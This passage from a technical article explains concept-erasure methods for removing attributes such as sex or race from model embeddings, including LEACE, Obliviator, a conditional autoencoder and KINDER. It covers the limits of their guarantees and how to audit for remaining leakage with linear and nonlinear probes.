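*LEACE* reports scrubbing part-of-speech information from seven language models with between 160 million and 30 billion parameters. The score was the number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. For the smallest LLaMA model, scrubbing with LEACE raised the score from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. SAL, an earlier method that uses perpendicular projections, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 achieved by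 ignoring context and predicting from the frequency of each word or word fragment. LEACE also did worse than this frequency baseline on the two largest Pythia models. On the largest, it raised the score from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 2.66 for the baseline.

LEACE can also make individual vectors longer (in the two-feature example, (0, 2) becomes (1, 2)), and at certain layers of some models the numbers grew until the calculation failed. The researchers fixed this by blending in some of the perpendicular projection, which never lengthens a vector. The blend still guarantees erasure because any weighted average of two matrices that send c to zero also sends c to zero.

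Part of speech is a demanding test because a model can hardly write a sentence without it. Sex or race might be much easier to remove, but this experiment did not try either, and *LEACE* leaves narrower concepts to future work. For now, concept scrubbing is better established as a way to study what models rely on than as a way to make them fair.

### What the guarantee covers

Linear erasure guarantees that every linear score has the same average in every group on the data used to fit the eraser. The guarantee does not cover new data, nonlinear scores, or group differences in anything other than the average.

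Linear erasure guarantees only that a linear classifier cannot recover the protected attribute directly from the representation. Even a chain of linear classifiers can get around this guarantee. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that when a linear classifier chooses among several categories, its choices can sometimes reveal the erased attribute completely, because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step.

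The guarantee also covers only average scores. Suppose that on some coordinate every woman has a value of 0, while nine men in ten have +1 and the tenth has −9. Both averages are zero, so the coordinate is linearly guarded, and logistic regression cannot use it to tell men from women. Yet a rule that classifies anyone above 0.5 as a man is right about every woman and nine-tenths of the men. This does not contradict the proof, which applies to convex losses, because classification error is not convex. For the same reason, a cut-off applied to scores with equal averages can still select men and women at different rates.

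LEACE's guarantee against linear probes holds only on the data used to fit the eraser, a restriction that is easy to overlook. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on photographs of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. A linear probe fitted and tested on the eraser's own data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. The mathematics guarantees that score, so an auditor learns nothing from it. On photographs of new people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model.

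The error arises because the eraser removes the difference between the groups' means in a sample, which is never quite the difference in the population. He and colleagues estimate what is left. Take whitened coordinates, in which each feature has a variance of about one within each group. If n people have labels and a share p of them belong to one group, the estimated difference in each coordinate has an error with a variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)). With d dimensions, the eraser removes one direction, and the errors in the others remain. The squared distance between the groups' means on new data is therefore about

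(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

The error is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the sample size. It does not depend on how strongly X originally revealed Z, if that signal was strong compared with the error.

If the vectors in each group follow a normal distribution, this distance converts into the AUROC of a linear probe aimed exactly along the leftover difference. With 768 dimensions, the size of the vectors in the face experiment, and two equal groups, the formula gives these figures:

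| People used to fit the eraser | AUROC for a perfectly aimed linear probe |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 |

A real attacker would do somewhat worse, because they would have to estimate the leftover direction from their own data. The face experiment fits the pattern, since each eraser was fitted on roughly 93,000 photographs.

Many organisations have far fewer labelled people than that. For the employer's 1,000 applicants the formula gives 0.89, but this assumes a good estimate of the covariance matrix, and 1,000 people are too few to estimate it well for 768 features. The eraser needs more people when the attribute is rare, about 13 times as many for the same accuracy if only 2% have it, as might be the case for a particular disability. Compressing the vectors to half as many dimensions first would reduce the error about as much as doubling the sample,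 but it may discard useful information.

All this assumes that the new people come from the same population as the old ones. If next year's applicants come from different colleges or write their résumés with different software, the group means may shift and the old eraser may miss the new difference, however large the original sample was. An organisation can avoid both problems by fitting the eraser on the vectors it plans to use or share, if it has labels for those people. The guarantee then holds exactly for them, though still only for linear readers and average scores.

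## Testing whether the attribute can still be recovered

An eraser can meet its guarantee without removing anything. In the earlier example, the signs of two coordinates agree for every man and disagree for every woman. The men lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), half at each, and the women at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so LEACE returns all four points unchanged, and the product of the coordinates still identifies everyone's sex. Logistic regression fitted to these points gives both coordinates a weight of zero and predicts a 50% chance of "man" for everyone.

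A linear score can also leak the protected attribute once someone applies a cut-off. The sum of the coordinates is 2 for half the men, −2 for the other half and 0 for every woman. Both groups average 0, as LEACE guarantees, but an employer that hires everyone with a score above 1 will hire half the men and no women.

### What a linear classifier can reveal

Ravfogel and colleagues studied when a linear classifier's output can reveal an attribute erased from its input. Full independence between the input and the attribute would rule this out, but a guarantee that covers only some predictors may not, because it may not cover later calculations.

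X is log-linearly guarded if the best log-linear predictor of Z (logistic regression, when Z has two values) reduces log loss by less than a small tolerance ε compared with a constant guess. *LEACE* uses a more general definition that covers every convex loss and allows no improvement. The two definitions agree for log loss if the first holds for every positive ε.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that guardedness limits what a yes-or-no classifier's answers can reveal, but only if "guarded" is defined using a restricted set of predictors. These predictors assign the same confidence to every guess, such as 90% "man" on one side of a flat boundary and 90% "woman" on the other, so they can lower their loss only by guessing right more often. If none of them beats a constant guess by ε, none can gain more than ε from a linear classifier's yes-or-no answers either. This is because the classifier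 also splits people at a flat boundary. Anyone guessing sex from its answers can only label the two sides, and the assumption already covers guesses of that form.

LEACE does not guarantee that this assumption holds. In the four-point example, the rule "man if the coordinates add up to more than 1" correctly classifies half the men and all the women, or 75% of people. The theorem therefore does not protect the women whom the employer's cut-off excludes.

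The result is more useful to an auditor when stated in terms of accuracy. Suppose half the people are men, and no linear classifier identifies sex more than two percentage points better than chance. Then no linear yes-or-no decision can select men and women at rates more than four percentage points apart. This is because the decision can itself be treated as a guess about sex, with "selected" meaning "man", and the accuracy of that guess is 50% plus half the gap in selection rates. In the example with four data points, the gap is 50 percentage points and the accuracy is 75%. The most accurate linear classifier is hard to find, since logistic regression does not directly maximize accuracy and, on those four data points, returns weights of zero.

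With more than two classes, a linear classifier can reveal Z completely. Suppose a model sends each applicant to one of four departments. It computes a linear score for each department and picks the highest:

| Applicants at | Accounts (x₁ + x₂) | Sales (−x₁ + x₂) | Legal (−x₁ − x₂) | Design (x₁ − x₂) | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), men | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Accounts |
| (−1, −1), men | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Legal |
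| (−1, 1), women | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Sales |
| (1, −1), women | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Design |

Men and women have the same average score for every department, but an applicant's department still reveals their sex. Predicting the class with the highest score divides the space into regions, and the predicted class reveals which region a person is in. The general theorem requires each region to contain people of only one group. Real data rarely meet this condition, so the leak will usually be partial.

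Much of the information about a protected attribute can still be recoverable after erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's vectors for web biographies, then trained classifiers to sort the biographies into whatever categories best revealed gender. Four to eight categories, unrelated to the writers' jobs, were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart, tested on 15 random pairs, made predictions that revealed much less about gender.

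The multiclass result also undermines the assumption in earlier work that a language model's last layer cannot recover an erased concept because the layer is linear. After that layer, the model chooses among thousands of possible words, which gives it far more regions than the four departments.

### Three probes on the same faces

The nonlinear probes in the face experiment by He and colleagues suggest that real embeddings resemble the four points to a worrying extent, even though nobody designs real embeddings to hide sex in a product of coordinates. The experiment used photographs from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people, with labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as smiling, blond hair and heavy make-up.

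The researchers explored their ideas on a fifth of the people and set aside the other 8,142 until they had fixed their hypotheses. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, one to erase and one to serve as the task label, and kept the 85 pairs with enough photographs of every combination. The four image encoders were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE.

In each of five rounds, the researchers held back a different fifth of the people for testing. They used 80% of the remaining people to fit the eraser and 20% to train attackers, setting aside a tenth of each group for choosing between models. Within a round, they never used the same person's photographs for more than one of these purposes. They trained the attackers on erased vectors. The neural network had two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units.

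| Probe after LEACE | Tested on | Average AUROC, by encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The eraser's own data | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear | New people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network | New people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The small excess over 0.5 in the second row is expected when an eraser is fitted to a finite sample. The third row shows a different kind of failure, which fitting the eraser on more data would not fix. LEACE removed one direction out of 768, and a modest network trained on about 23,000 photographs could still predict the attribute from what remained. Among photographs with the same task label, the best attackers kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of the advantage over guessing that they had before erasure.

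Most of these attributes are not sensitive, and they are plainly visible in a face. A less visible attribute might be harder to recover. But the experiment shows that removal can work almost perfectly against a linear probe and still give almost no protection against a nonlinear one.

### The lesson of adversarial training

Adversarial training, an earlier approach to erasure, had already produced this kind of false reassurance. An encoder learns its main task while a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict Z from the encoder's output. Training penalises the encoder whenever the adversary succeeds. Once the adversary does no better than chance, the attribute appears to have been removed.

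In 2018 Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tested this with encoders trained on tweets. They froze each encoder after its adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance, then trained a new classifier on the encoder's output. It could still predict the writer's gender, age or race better than chance. The encoder had learned to fool one adversary during training, which is easier than removing the information. Auditors should not accept the score of an adversary used in the erasure as evidence that the attribute is gone.

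*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019) qualified this finding a year later. The group, which included Elazar, repeated the tests for age and gender, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On tweets by new authors from the original collection, the classifier identified the age group correctly 53.5% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 67.9% without it. For gender, the figures were 53.7% and 56.8%.

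Barrett and colleagues then applied the same classifiers to other collections of tweets, social media posts, blogs and hotel reviews. Of the 16 resulting scores, 14 were within two points of 50%. They concluded that the classifiers had learned patterns specific to one sample, and that these patterns would not bias decisions about new people.

That conclusion goes a little too far. Classifiers for encoders without adversarial training also failed on the other collections, so the test cannot show that adversarial training worked. The researchers reused classifiers from the first collection instead of training new ones on each of the others, and someone with labelled examples from the new population might have done better. Their results are a good reason to test on new samples, but a classifier's failure on a new collection does not show that the attribute has been removed.

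### How to run an audit

The procedure below assumes that an organisation has labels for Z and wants to know what its erased vectors reveal.

1. Divide people, not records, into separate sets for fitting the eraser, training the attackers and testing them. If photographs of one person end up in two sets, an attacker can score well by recognising the person.
2. Choose the attackers, the subgroups and the pass mark before looking at any results. It is too easy to find a pass mark that the eraser has already met.
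3. Train new attackers on the erased vectors. Include logistic regression and several nonlinear models of different types, such as neural networks of different sizes and a tree-based model. Use separate validation data, not the test set, to choose the best one.
4. Run the same attackers on the original vectors. If they fail there too, they are too weak, or have too few labels, to reveal anything about the eraser.
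5. Test on new people, and on data from the place and period in which the system will run. Train attackers on some of the new data as well as reusing the old ones.
6. Report the results for each subgroup, with confidence intervals.

Step 3 needs several types of attacker because an eraser may protect against one type and not another. Some nonlinear erasers rely on a kernel, a formula for the similarity of two vectors that determines which nonlinear patterns the eraser can detect. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, note that earlier kernel methods protect only against a specific class of attacker. Linear probes are necessary even when the eraser is nonlinear. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, warn that their method, which makes the groups' distributions as similar as possible, does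 not force the means to be equal, so they offer a version that applies a LEACE-based projection first.

The threshold cannot be exactly 0.5, because an attacker that has learned nothing will sometimes score higher by luck. He and colleagues measured how much higher by shuffling the labels of Z among photographs with the same task label in the attackers' training data and repeating the attack many times. For the faces, this gave a threshold of 0.523, and a real attack that scored above it was unlikely to have done so by luck.

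An overall AUROC can hide serious leaks in small groups. Suppose that 25 of the employer's 500 men and 25 of the 500 women went to single-sex colleges, and that an attacker can identify their sex with certainty from the erased vectors but can learn nothing about anyone else's. The best attacker's overall AUROC would be only about 0.55. A faint signal spread over all 1,000 applicants could produce the same score and would be far less worrying. Only results by subgroup can distinguish these cases, and the distinction may matter in court because the first case exposes the sex of 50 people.

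Confidence intervals matter most for small organisations. If the employer tests an attacker on 200 people, half of them men, an attacker that has learned nothing will usually have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58. An attacker that scores 0.5 could therefore still have a true AUROC of 0.55. Rotating the test set so that all 1,000 applicants are tested narrows the range to about 0.46 to 0.54.

The bootstrap is a common way to compute an interval. It draws people at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the AUROC each time. The study by He and colleagues did this 1,000 times, drawing people rather than photographs because several photographs of one person are not independent evidence. Its intervals do not include the variation from retraining the attackers. To examine that variation, Barrett and colleagues trained ten attackers on different random halves of their training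 data.

Different faults tend to produce recognisable patterns in the results:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A linear probe scores exactly 0.5 | The auditor tested it on the eraser's own data |
| A linear probe scores slightly above 0.5 on new people | The eraser had too few people for the number of dimensions |
| Linear probes are near 0.5 and neural networks far above it | The signal is nonlinear, and a linear eraser cannot remove it |
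| Neural networks are near 0.5 and linear probes above it | A nonlinear eraser left a difference in means |
| The training adversary is at chance and a new attacker is not | The encoder learned to defeat that adversary |
| An attack works on one sample and fails on another | The pattern was local, or the attacker needs retraining |
| Every attacker fails, even on the original vectors | The attackers are too weak to test the eraser |

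These tests take little computing time, so labels are likely to be the main constraint. The face experiment took 5,100 runs, averaging about 50 seconds each on one high-end graphics processor. Each run involved fitting the eraser, if there was one, and then training and testing the probes and attackers.

### Why a failed attack never proves absence

If an attack model can predict the attribute for people who were not in its training data, the representation still contains information about the attribute. A failed attack shows only that one type of model, with a certain amount of data and training, did not recover it.

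The four-point example can be made much harder. Suppose there are 30 coordinates, each equally often +1 and −1, and the product of all 30 is +1 for men and −1 for women. Any 29 of them reveal nothing about sex. An attacker would have to find the rule that combines all 30, which have about a billion possible sign patterns, and ordinary training is very unlikely to succeed. Someone who knew the rule could identify everyone's sex by multiplying the coordinates. *LEACE* mentions an even worse case, in which X contains Z in encrypted form. No feasible attack would then recover Z without the key, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

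Using more flexible attackers does not solve the problem, because with a limited sample, a complicated enough function can make two unrelated things appear linked. Akbari and colleagues explain that statistical tests of independence therefore assume that any real link is reasonably smooth. An auditor who makes that assumption may miss a jagged pattern like the product of 30 signs.

Deliberate encryption is unlikely in an ordinary embedding, so if several strong attackers with plenty of labels fail, that is real evidence that recovery is difficult. An honest report states what was tried, for example that none of five attackers trained on 20,000 people exceeded 0.53. The claim that the vectors contain no information about sex is much stronger, and supporting it would require knowing how the vectors were produced, for example having proof that every input was independent of sex.

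### Which readers count

People who work on erasure disagree about how much it matters that a neural network could recover sex from the employer's erased vectors. It may seem unimportant if the employer feeds those vectors only to a logistic regression.

The argument for considering only the deployed system is that erasure is meant to stop a model from using Z. *LEACE* argues that if no predictor in some family can detect Z, a model cannot use Z either, provided the family is rich enough compared with the model. A logistic regression cannot multiply two coordinates, so a pattern that depends on multiplication cannot affect its scores. Removing that pattern could destroy information about who is qualified without helping the applicants. The biography experiment supports this view, since classifiers built to expose gender revealed far more about it than classifiers built to predict professions.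 Ravfogel and colleagues advise choosing an erasure method with a specific adversary in mind.

This argument is sound, but people often apply it to too small a part of the system. A hiring system has a cut-off as well as a score, and in the four-point example a cut-off was enough to exclude every woman. A system that sorts people into several categories, or passes its output to another model, can recover even more about the protected attribute. The employer therefore has to test every step up to the final decision.

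The argument for testing whether other models can recover the attribute is that vectors often outlast the model they were made for. An employer may replace its logistic regression with a neural network next year and keep the old eraser. Hospitals increasingly share embeddings instead of images, and He and colleagues point out that the recipients can train any model they like. In their scenario, a hospital in a shared project trains a model on the erased vectors, using its own patients' records as labels, and infers a sensitive attribute of other hospitals' patients without needing access to the eraser. Data protection law may also cover what a recipient could deduce, even if no one has done so.

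If developers build linear erasure into the training of a neural network, the network might learn to encode the attribute in a nonlinear form that the eraser cannot detect but later layers can use. *LEACE* leaves open whether this would happen. If it did, later layers of the deployed system would recover the attribute, and a linear audit at each layer would miss the nonlinear encoding.

Nobody can test every possible way of recovering the attribute, so those who take the broader view also have to choose which attackers to test against. A sensible choice is any attacker with the data, skill and motive that someone with access to the vectors might plausibly have. If the vectors leave the organisation, such an attacker could easily have a small neural network and a few thousand labels.

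The choice therefore depends mainly on who controls the vectors. An employer that keeps them in-house and uses them only as input to a logistic regression can reasonably accept that a neural network recovers the attribute with an AUROC of 0.9, provided that the final decisions pass their own tests and the employer repeats the audit whenever the model changes. A hospital that publishes vectors with the same score has disclosed the attribute, because it can't control which models recipients train on them.

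## Erasing against nonlinear recovery

A hospital that shares vectors with outside researchers needs an eraser that also works against neural networks. The strictest standard is full independence, meaning the erased vectors have the same distribution in every group. If the attribute is sex, every region of the space must contain the same share of the men as of the women, so an attacker who sees one vector can only guess from the sizes of the groups.

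### The most an eraser can keep

Full independence limits how much of the original vector can survive. The limit uses entropy, H(X), the average number of bits it takes to say which vector a person has. H(X|Z) is the average number it still takes once someone knows the person's Z. If R is the erased vector and is fully independent of Z, then

I(R; X) ≤ H(X|Z)

where I(R; X), the mutual information, is the number of bits that R reveals about X. The proof has three steps:

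1. The eraser sees only X, so Z adds nothing to what X already says about R. R therefore reveals as much about X alone as about X and Z together.
2. What R reveals about the pair is what it reveals about Z, which is zero, plus what it reveals about X to someone who knows Z.
3. The second quantity equals H(X|Z) − H(X|R, Z), and entropy is never negative.

R reaches the limit when R and Z together determine X, because H(X|R, Z) is then zero.

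An eraser can reach this limit in the four-point example, where the men lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the women at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Identifying a point takes two bits, one of which is the person's sex, so an eraser can keep at most one bit. It can do this by deleting the second coordinate and keeping the first, which is +1 for half of each sex. Anyone who knows the first coordinate and the person's sex can work out the second, so the eraser has removed only the information about sex.

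Sometimes no eraser can get near the limit. The cleanest representation in the running example is a single number that is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for the rest. An eraser that sees only this number can keep none of its information, because 60% of the men and only 30% of the women have a 1. However the eraser recodes or randomises the number, its output will differ between the sexes unless it treats ones and zeros exactly alike. This happens even though H(X) is 0.99 bits and H(X|Z) is 0.93, which suggests that making the representation independent of sex should remove little information.

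### Perfect erasure functions

In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) look for erasers that reach the limit. They assume that X has finitely many possible values, as the vectors for a fixed vocabulary do, and more values than there are groups. They also assume that the groups do not overlap. For example, no man has the same vector as any woman, so the eraser can compute each person's group from X.

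The limit can be reached when the two groups' distributions have the same probabilities, even if they assign them to different vectors. If the most common vector among men belongs to 10% of them, the most common vector among women must also belong to 10%, and the same must hold for the second most common, the third, and so on. A perfect erasure function then pairs each vector found among men with an equally common one found among women and gives both the same code.

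If the distributions do not match, the eraser uses one common distribution of codes and assigns people to codes partly at random, so that every group has that distribution. The goal is to find the assignment that keeps the most information about X. Finding it exactly is computationally hard, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum for each pair of distributions. The result is fully independent of Z but falls short of the limit.

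Information about X is not the same as useful information. Suppose that X records each applicant's sex and qualification, and that the eraser gives code A to 60% of each sex and code B to the other 40%. Here are two ways to do it:

| | Code A | Code B | Kept about X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 300 qualified men, 300 unqualified women | 200 unqualified men, 50 unqualified women, 150 qualified women | 0.76 bits |
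| Second rule | 300 qualified men, 150 qualified women, 150 unqualified women | 200 unqualified men, 200 unqualified women | 0.63 bits |

Both codes are independent of sex. A perfect erasure function would use the first rule because that rule keeps more bits, although it nearly destroys the information the employer wants. Under the first rule, half the people with an A are qualified, compared with 37.5% of those with a B. Under the second, the shares are 75% and zero. Both rules also give different codes to some men and women with the same qualification, which carries the same legal risk as Oracle LEACE.

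Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reached the limit in tests on artificial data with matching distributions. They also erased gender from word vectors and religion from OpenAI's embeddings of online comments. Their method leaked less than competing methods and kept about as much information as the other nonlinear ones. But the guarantee requires knowing how common each vector is in each group, and they had to estimate this from samples. Each comment embedding has 3,072 numbers, so almost every vector is unique and the estimates are rough.

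### Measuring nonlinear dependence

Most current methods avoid estimating whole distributions. They use a kernel, or similarity formula, to measure how strongly the vectors depend on Z. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) turns these similarities into a single number. For n people, let K be the table of similarities between their vectors, and let L be a table with a 1 for each pair in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. Then

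HSIC = trace(K C L C) / n²

where multiplying by C subtracts the averages. With two groups, this simplifies to

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² × (S_mm + S_ww − 2S_mw)

where p is the share of men, S_mm is the average similarity between two men, S_ww between two women, and S_mw between a man and a woman. If men's vectors resemble each other more than they resemble women's, the vectors reveal something about sex.

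In the four-point example with 2σ² = 4, two random men are at the same point half the time, with a similarity of 1, and at opposite corners otherwise, with a similarity of 0.14. Their average similarity is 0.57, as it is for two random women. A man and a woman are always at neighbouring corners, with a similarity of 0.37. HSIC is 0.05, so it detects the pattern. If an ordinary dot product replaces the Gaussian kernel, all three averages are zero and so is HSIC, which is why linear methods find nothing to remove.

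With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero in the whole population only if the vectors are fully independent of Z. In a sample, however, Akbari and colleagues found that a narrow kernel can pick up accidental patterns and cause the method to erase too aggressively.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's density matching method has the same goal, and it works by making the groups' distributions as similar as possible. With two groups, the bracketed term in the second formula is a squared distance between their distributions, so driving HSIC to zero is equivalent to matching the distributions.

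### Removing the dependence in rounds

Akbari and colleagues built their eraser, Obliviator, around HSIC. It works in rounds:

1. Train a small neural network to rewrite the vectors. The training penalises HSIC between the new vectors and Z. It rewards HSIC with the original vectors, with the vectors at the start of the round and, if labels are available, with W.
2. Look for smooth functions of the rewritten vectors that correlate strongly with the things worth keeping and have zero covariance with Z. The strongest of these functions become the coordinates for the next round.
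3. Repeat until the best attacker does about as well as someone who always guesses the larger group.

HSIC adds many patterns into one total, so training tends to lose weak but useful ones. The second step brings those patterns forward so that the next round is more likely to keep them.

Erasing in one round with a single network did not work. The accuracy of attackers and of the main task fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before erasure was complete. In one such test, neural-network attackers did no better than chance, while a support vector machine, a classifier that also uses a kernel, still identified gender about 80% of the time. The neural networks failed because they were hard to train on those vectors. Once the second step had compressed the vectors, the neural networks did as well as the support vector machine.

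The last traces of a protected attribute take the longest to remove. On BERT's vectors for biographies, Obliviator took 483 seconds to bring the accuracy of predicting gender from 99.4% down to chance without using profession labels. It spent 324 of those seconds getting from 60% to chance.

### When the fitting data are skewed

Akbari and colleagues also tested Obliviator when Z and W were associated in the data used to fit it. They used happy and sad tweets written in African-American English or Standard American English, with dialect as a stand-in for race. In the balanced version, the tweets of each sentiment were split evenly between the dialects. In the 80% version, African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. They fitted Obliviator without the sentiment labels.

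The table shows how accurately a classifier could predict sentiment as erasure brought the accuracy of predicting race down:

| Accuracy at predicting race | Balanced | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Reducing race accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one percentage point in the balanced data and by more than 14 points in the most skewed data. The researchers' explanation is that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of the true dependence between the vectors and race.

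Simple arithmetic may explain much of the drop. Suppose a sentiment classifier has accuracy a on every dialect. In the 80% version, guessing "African-American English" whenever the classifier answers "happy" will be right 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) of the time. To keep that figure at 55%, a can be at most about 58%, very near the measured 57.8%. The same calculation gives 62.5% for the 70% version, against a measured 62.8%. It fits the 60% version less well, giving 75% against a measured 69.6%.

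An eraser treats an association the same way whether it comes from how the data were collected or exists in the population. If it comes from data collection, balancing the data before fitting the eraser should avoid most of the loss. In the running example, the association is real, so it would still be present among the employer's applicants even if the fitting data were balanced.

### Rebuilding the vector from a code and Z

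In October 2026, Simai and colleagues published a simpler method, a conditional autoencoder. It consists of two small neural networks:

1. An encoder turns X into a code R of 512 numbers.
2. A decoder receives R and the person's Z and tries to rebuild X.
3. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between R and Z. A larger multiple means stronger erasure.

The decoder receives Z separately, so R must carry only the other information, without which the reconstruction will be poor. In the four-point example, an ideal encoder would keep the first coordinate, and the decoder would restore the second by copying the first for men and flipping its sign for women. After training, an organisation needs only the encoder, which does not require anyone's Z.

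Perfect reconstruction means that R and Z determine X, which is exactly the condition for reaching the H(X|Z) limit. Obliviator rewards HSIC with the original vectors, which is a less reliable guide because, as Simai and colleagues point out, shrinking a code can bring HSIC close to zero without losing any information.

Their main theorem assumes that Z and U, which is everything else about a person, together produce X. It also assumes that no two combinations of Z and U produce the same X, and that U is independent of Z. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and R is fully independent of Z, then R keeps all the information in U. The theorem therefore assumes that Z is erased and proves that nothing else is lost. A second result covers imperfect reconstruction. If small differences in X always come with small differences in U, then a small reconstruction error means that U can still be recovered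 with a small error. This result also puts no limit on how much R leaks about Z.

The assumption that U is independent of Z fails in the cases that matter most here. In the running example, U includes the qualification, which is entangled with sex.

Simai and colleagues relaxed the assumption in a simulation. U was three random numbers, and Z divided people into four equal groups. They varied the link between Z and the first number from none to complete and kept the other two unrelated to Z. At every link strength, a neural-network attacker predicted Z with close to 25% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The first became steadily harder to recover as the link strengthened, but most of its information survived up to about the middle of the range.

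The loss fell entirely on the feature associated with Z. This is reassuring for the unrelated features, though the simulated vectors had only 16 numbers and the test used one type of attacker. It is less reassuring for an employer, because in a hiring system the feature associated with Z could be the qualification itself.

Given a different Z, the decoder can also produce a version of the same vector for another group, which might make swap tests possible for things like writing style. On BERT's biography vectors, a gender classifier assigned at least 99% of the converted vectors to the new gender. But if the qualification is entangled with sex, the conversion may change the qualification too.

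### Results on biographies

The standard comparison uses the same web biographies as the tests of R-LACE and LEACE. In this version of the data, always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time, and BERT's vectors gave 80.5% for profession before erasure. Simai and colleagues compared the two methods at roughly equal leakage on vectors from four language models:

| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, autoencoder |
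|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

The ranges cover Obliviator with and without profession labels, which the autoencoder never used. The autoencoder was also faster. Its longest run on BERT's vectors took about nine minutes, while 15 rounds of Obliviator were projected to take 25. LLaMA's vectors leaked the most, at more than nine points above guessing, even though its 81% looks like the best result in the table.

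Other classifiers also recovered little gender information from BERT's vectors. A support vector machine identified gender correctly 54.3% of the time, and a nearest-neighbour classifier did so 56.8% of the time.

The autoencoder's lead is large enough that it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Its designers ran the comparison and reported the best of five training runs for each setting, selected by the same balance of leakage and accuracy that they were comparing, so a typical run may do worse. Akbari and colleagues had reported only a mild loss of profession accuracy on DeepSeek's vectors when Obliviator used profession labels. That is hard to reconcile with a figure of 70% at best, since accuracy before erasure was 84.8%.

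### Several attributes at once

An employer may need to erase sex, race and age together. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, designed a projection that can treat each combination of attributes as a group. It has three steps:

1. Convert each vector into several hundred new features, each the cosine of a random weighted sum of the old ones. Dot products between the new vectors approximate the Gaussian kernel.
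2. Average the new vectors within each group to get one "prototype" per group. More demanding versions also compare the groups' covariances and further statistics.
3. Find the directions in which the prototypes differ and project them out.

The projection can edit finished vectors, or it can sit inside a model during training so that the later layers adapt to it.

The theory guarantees that the chosen statistics agree across groups after the projection, which may be well short of full independence. The simplest version equalises only the averages of the new features. In the four-point example, it removes one direction from those features but leaves the four points distinct, so an attacker who learns which point is which can still identify everyone's sex. If the projection also equalises the covariances, all four points collapse into one, which erases the bit worth keeping along with sex.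 Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence only under extra conditions, for instance that the chosen statistics determine each group's whole distribution.

On the biographies, KINDER raised profession accuracy from 80.9% to 81.9%. The comparison reports differences in accuracy between men and women but not how well an attacker could recover gender, so it can't be compared with the figures for the other two methods. The tests with several attributes have the same limitation. In a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, KINDER handled sex, race and age together and kept accuracy at 92%. These results show that a single projection can serve several attributes without ruining a model, but they are weak evidence about leakage.

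Combining attributes also leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 groups, or an average of 25 people each among the employer's 1,000 applicants. The error bound in *KINDER* depends on the smallest group. One of its datasets has 9,432 eye images, but fewer than ten came from Asian Hispanic men, too few for a dependable average.

### How far the guarantees reach

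The nonlinear methods aim for much more than LEACE does, but their proofs rest on conditions that nobody can fully check in a sample.

| Eraser | What the proof covers | What the proof takes for granted | Evidence on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Equal group means in the fitting data | Labels for Z | Linear probes at exactly 0.5 |
| Perfect erasure functions | Full independence | Known distributions and groups that do not overlap | Lower estimated leakage |
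| Obliviator | Nothing about the trained eraser | Not applicable | Failed attacks |
| Conditional autoencoder | Nothing lost except Z | A code independent of Z, perfect reconstruction, and U independent of Z | Failed attacks and tests of independence |
| KINDER | Equal values of the chosen statistics | Exact group statistics for the whole population | Mostly differences in accuracy between groups |

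Failed attacks cannot prove independence, so Simai and colleagues also tested for it directly. They calculated the HSIC between the codes and Z for tweets that the autoencoder had not seen, then shuffled the labels of Z 500 times and recalculated it. If the real value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size, for the sentiment data and for a second set of tweets in which the task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user:

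| Tweets in each sample | Rejections, sentiment data | Rejections, mention data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

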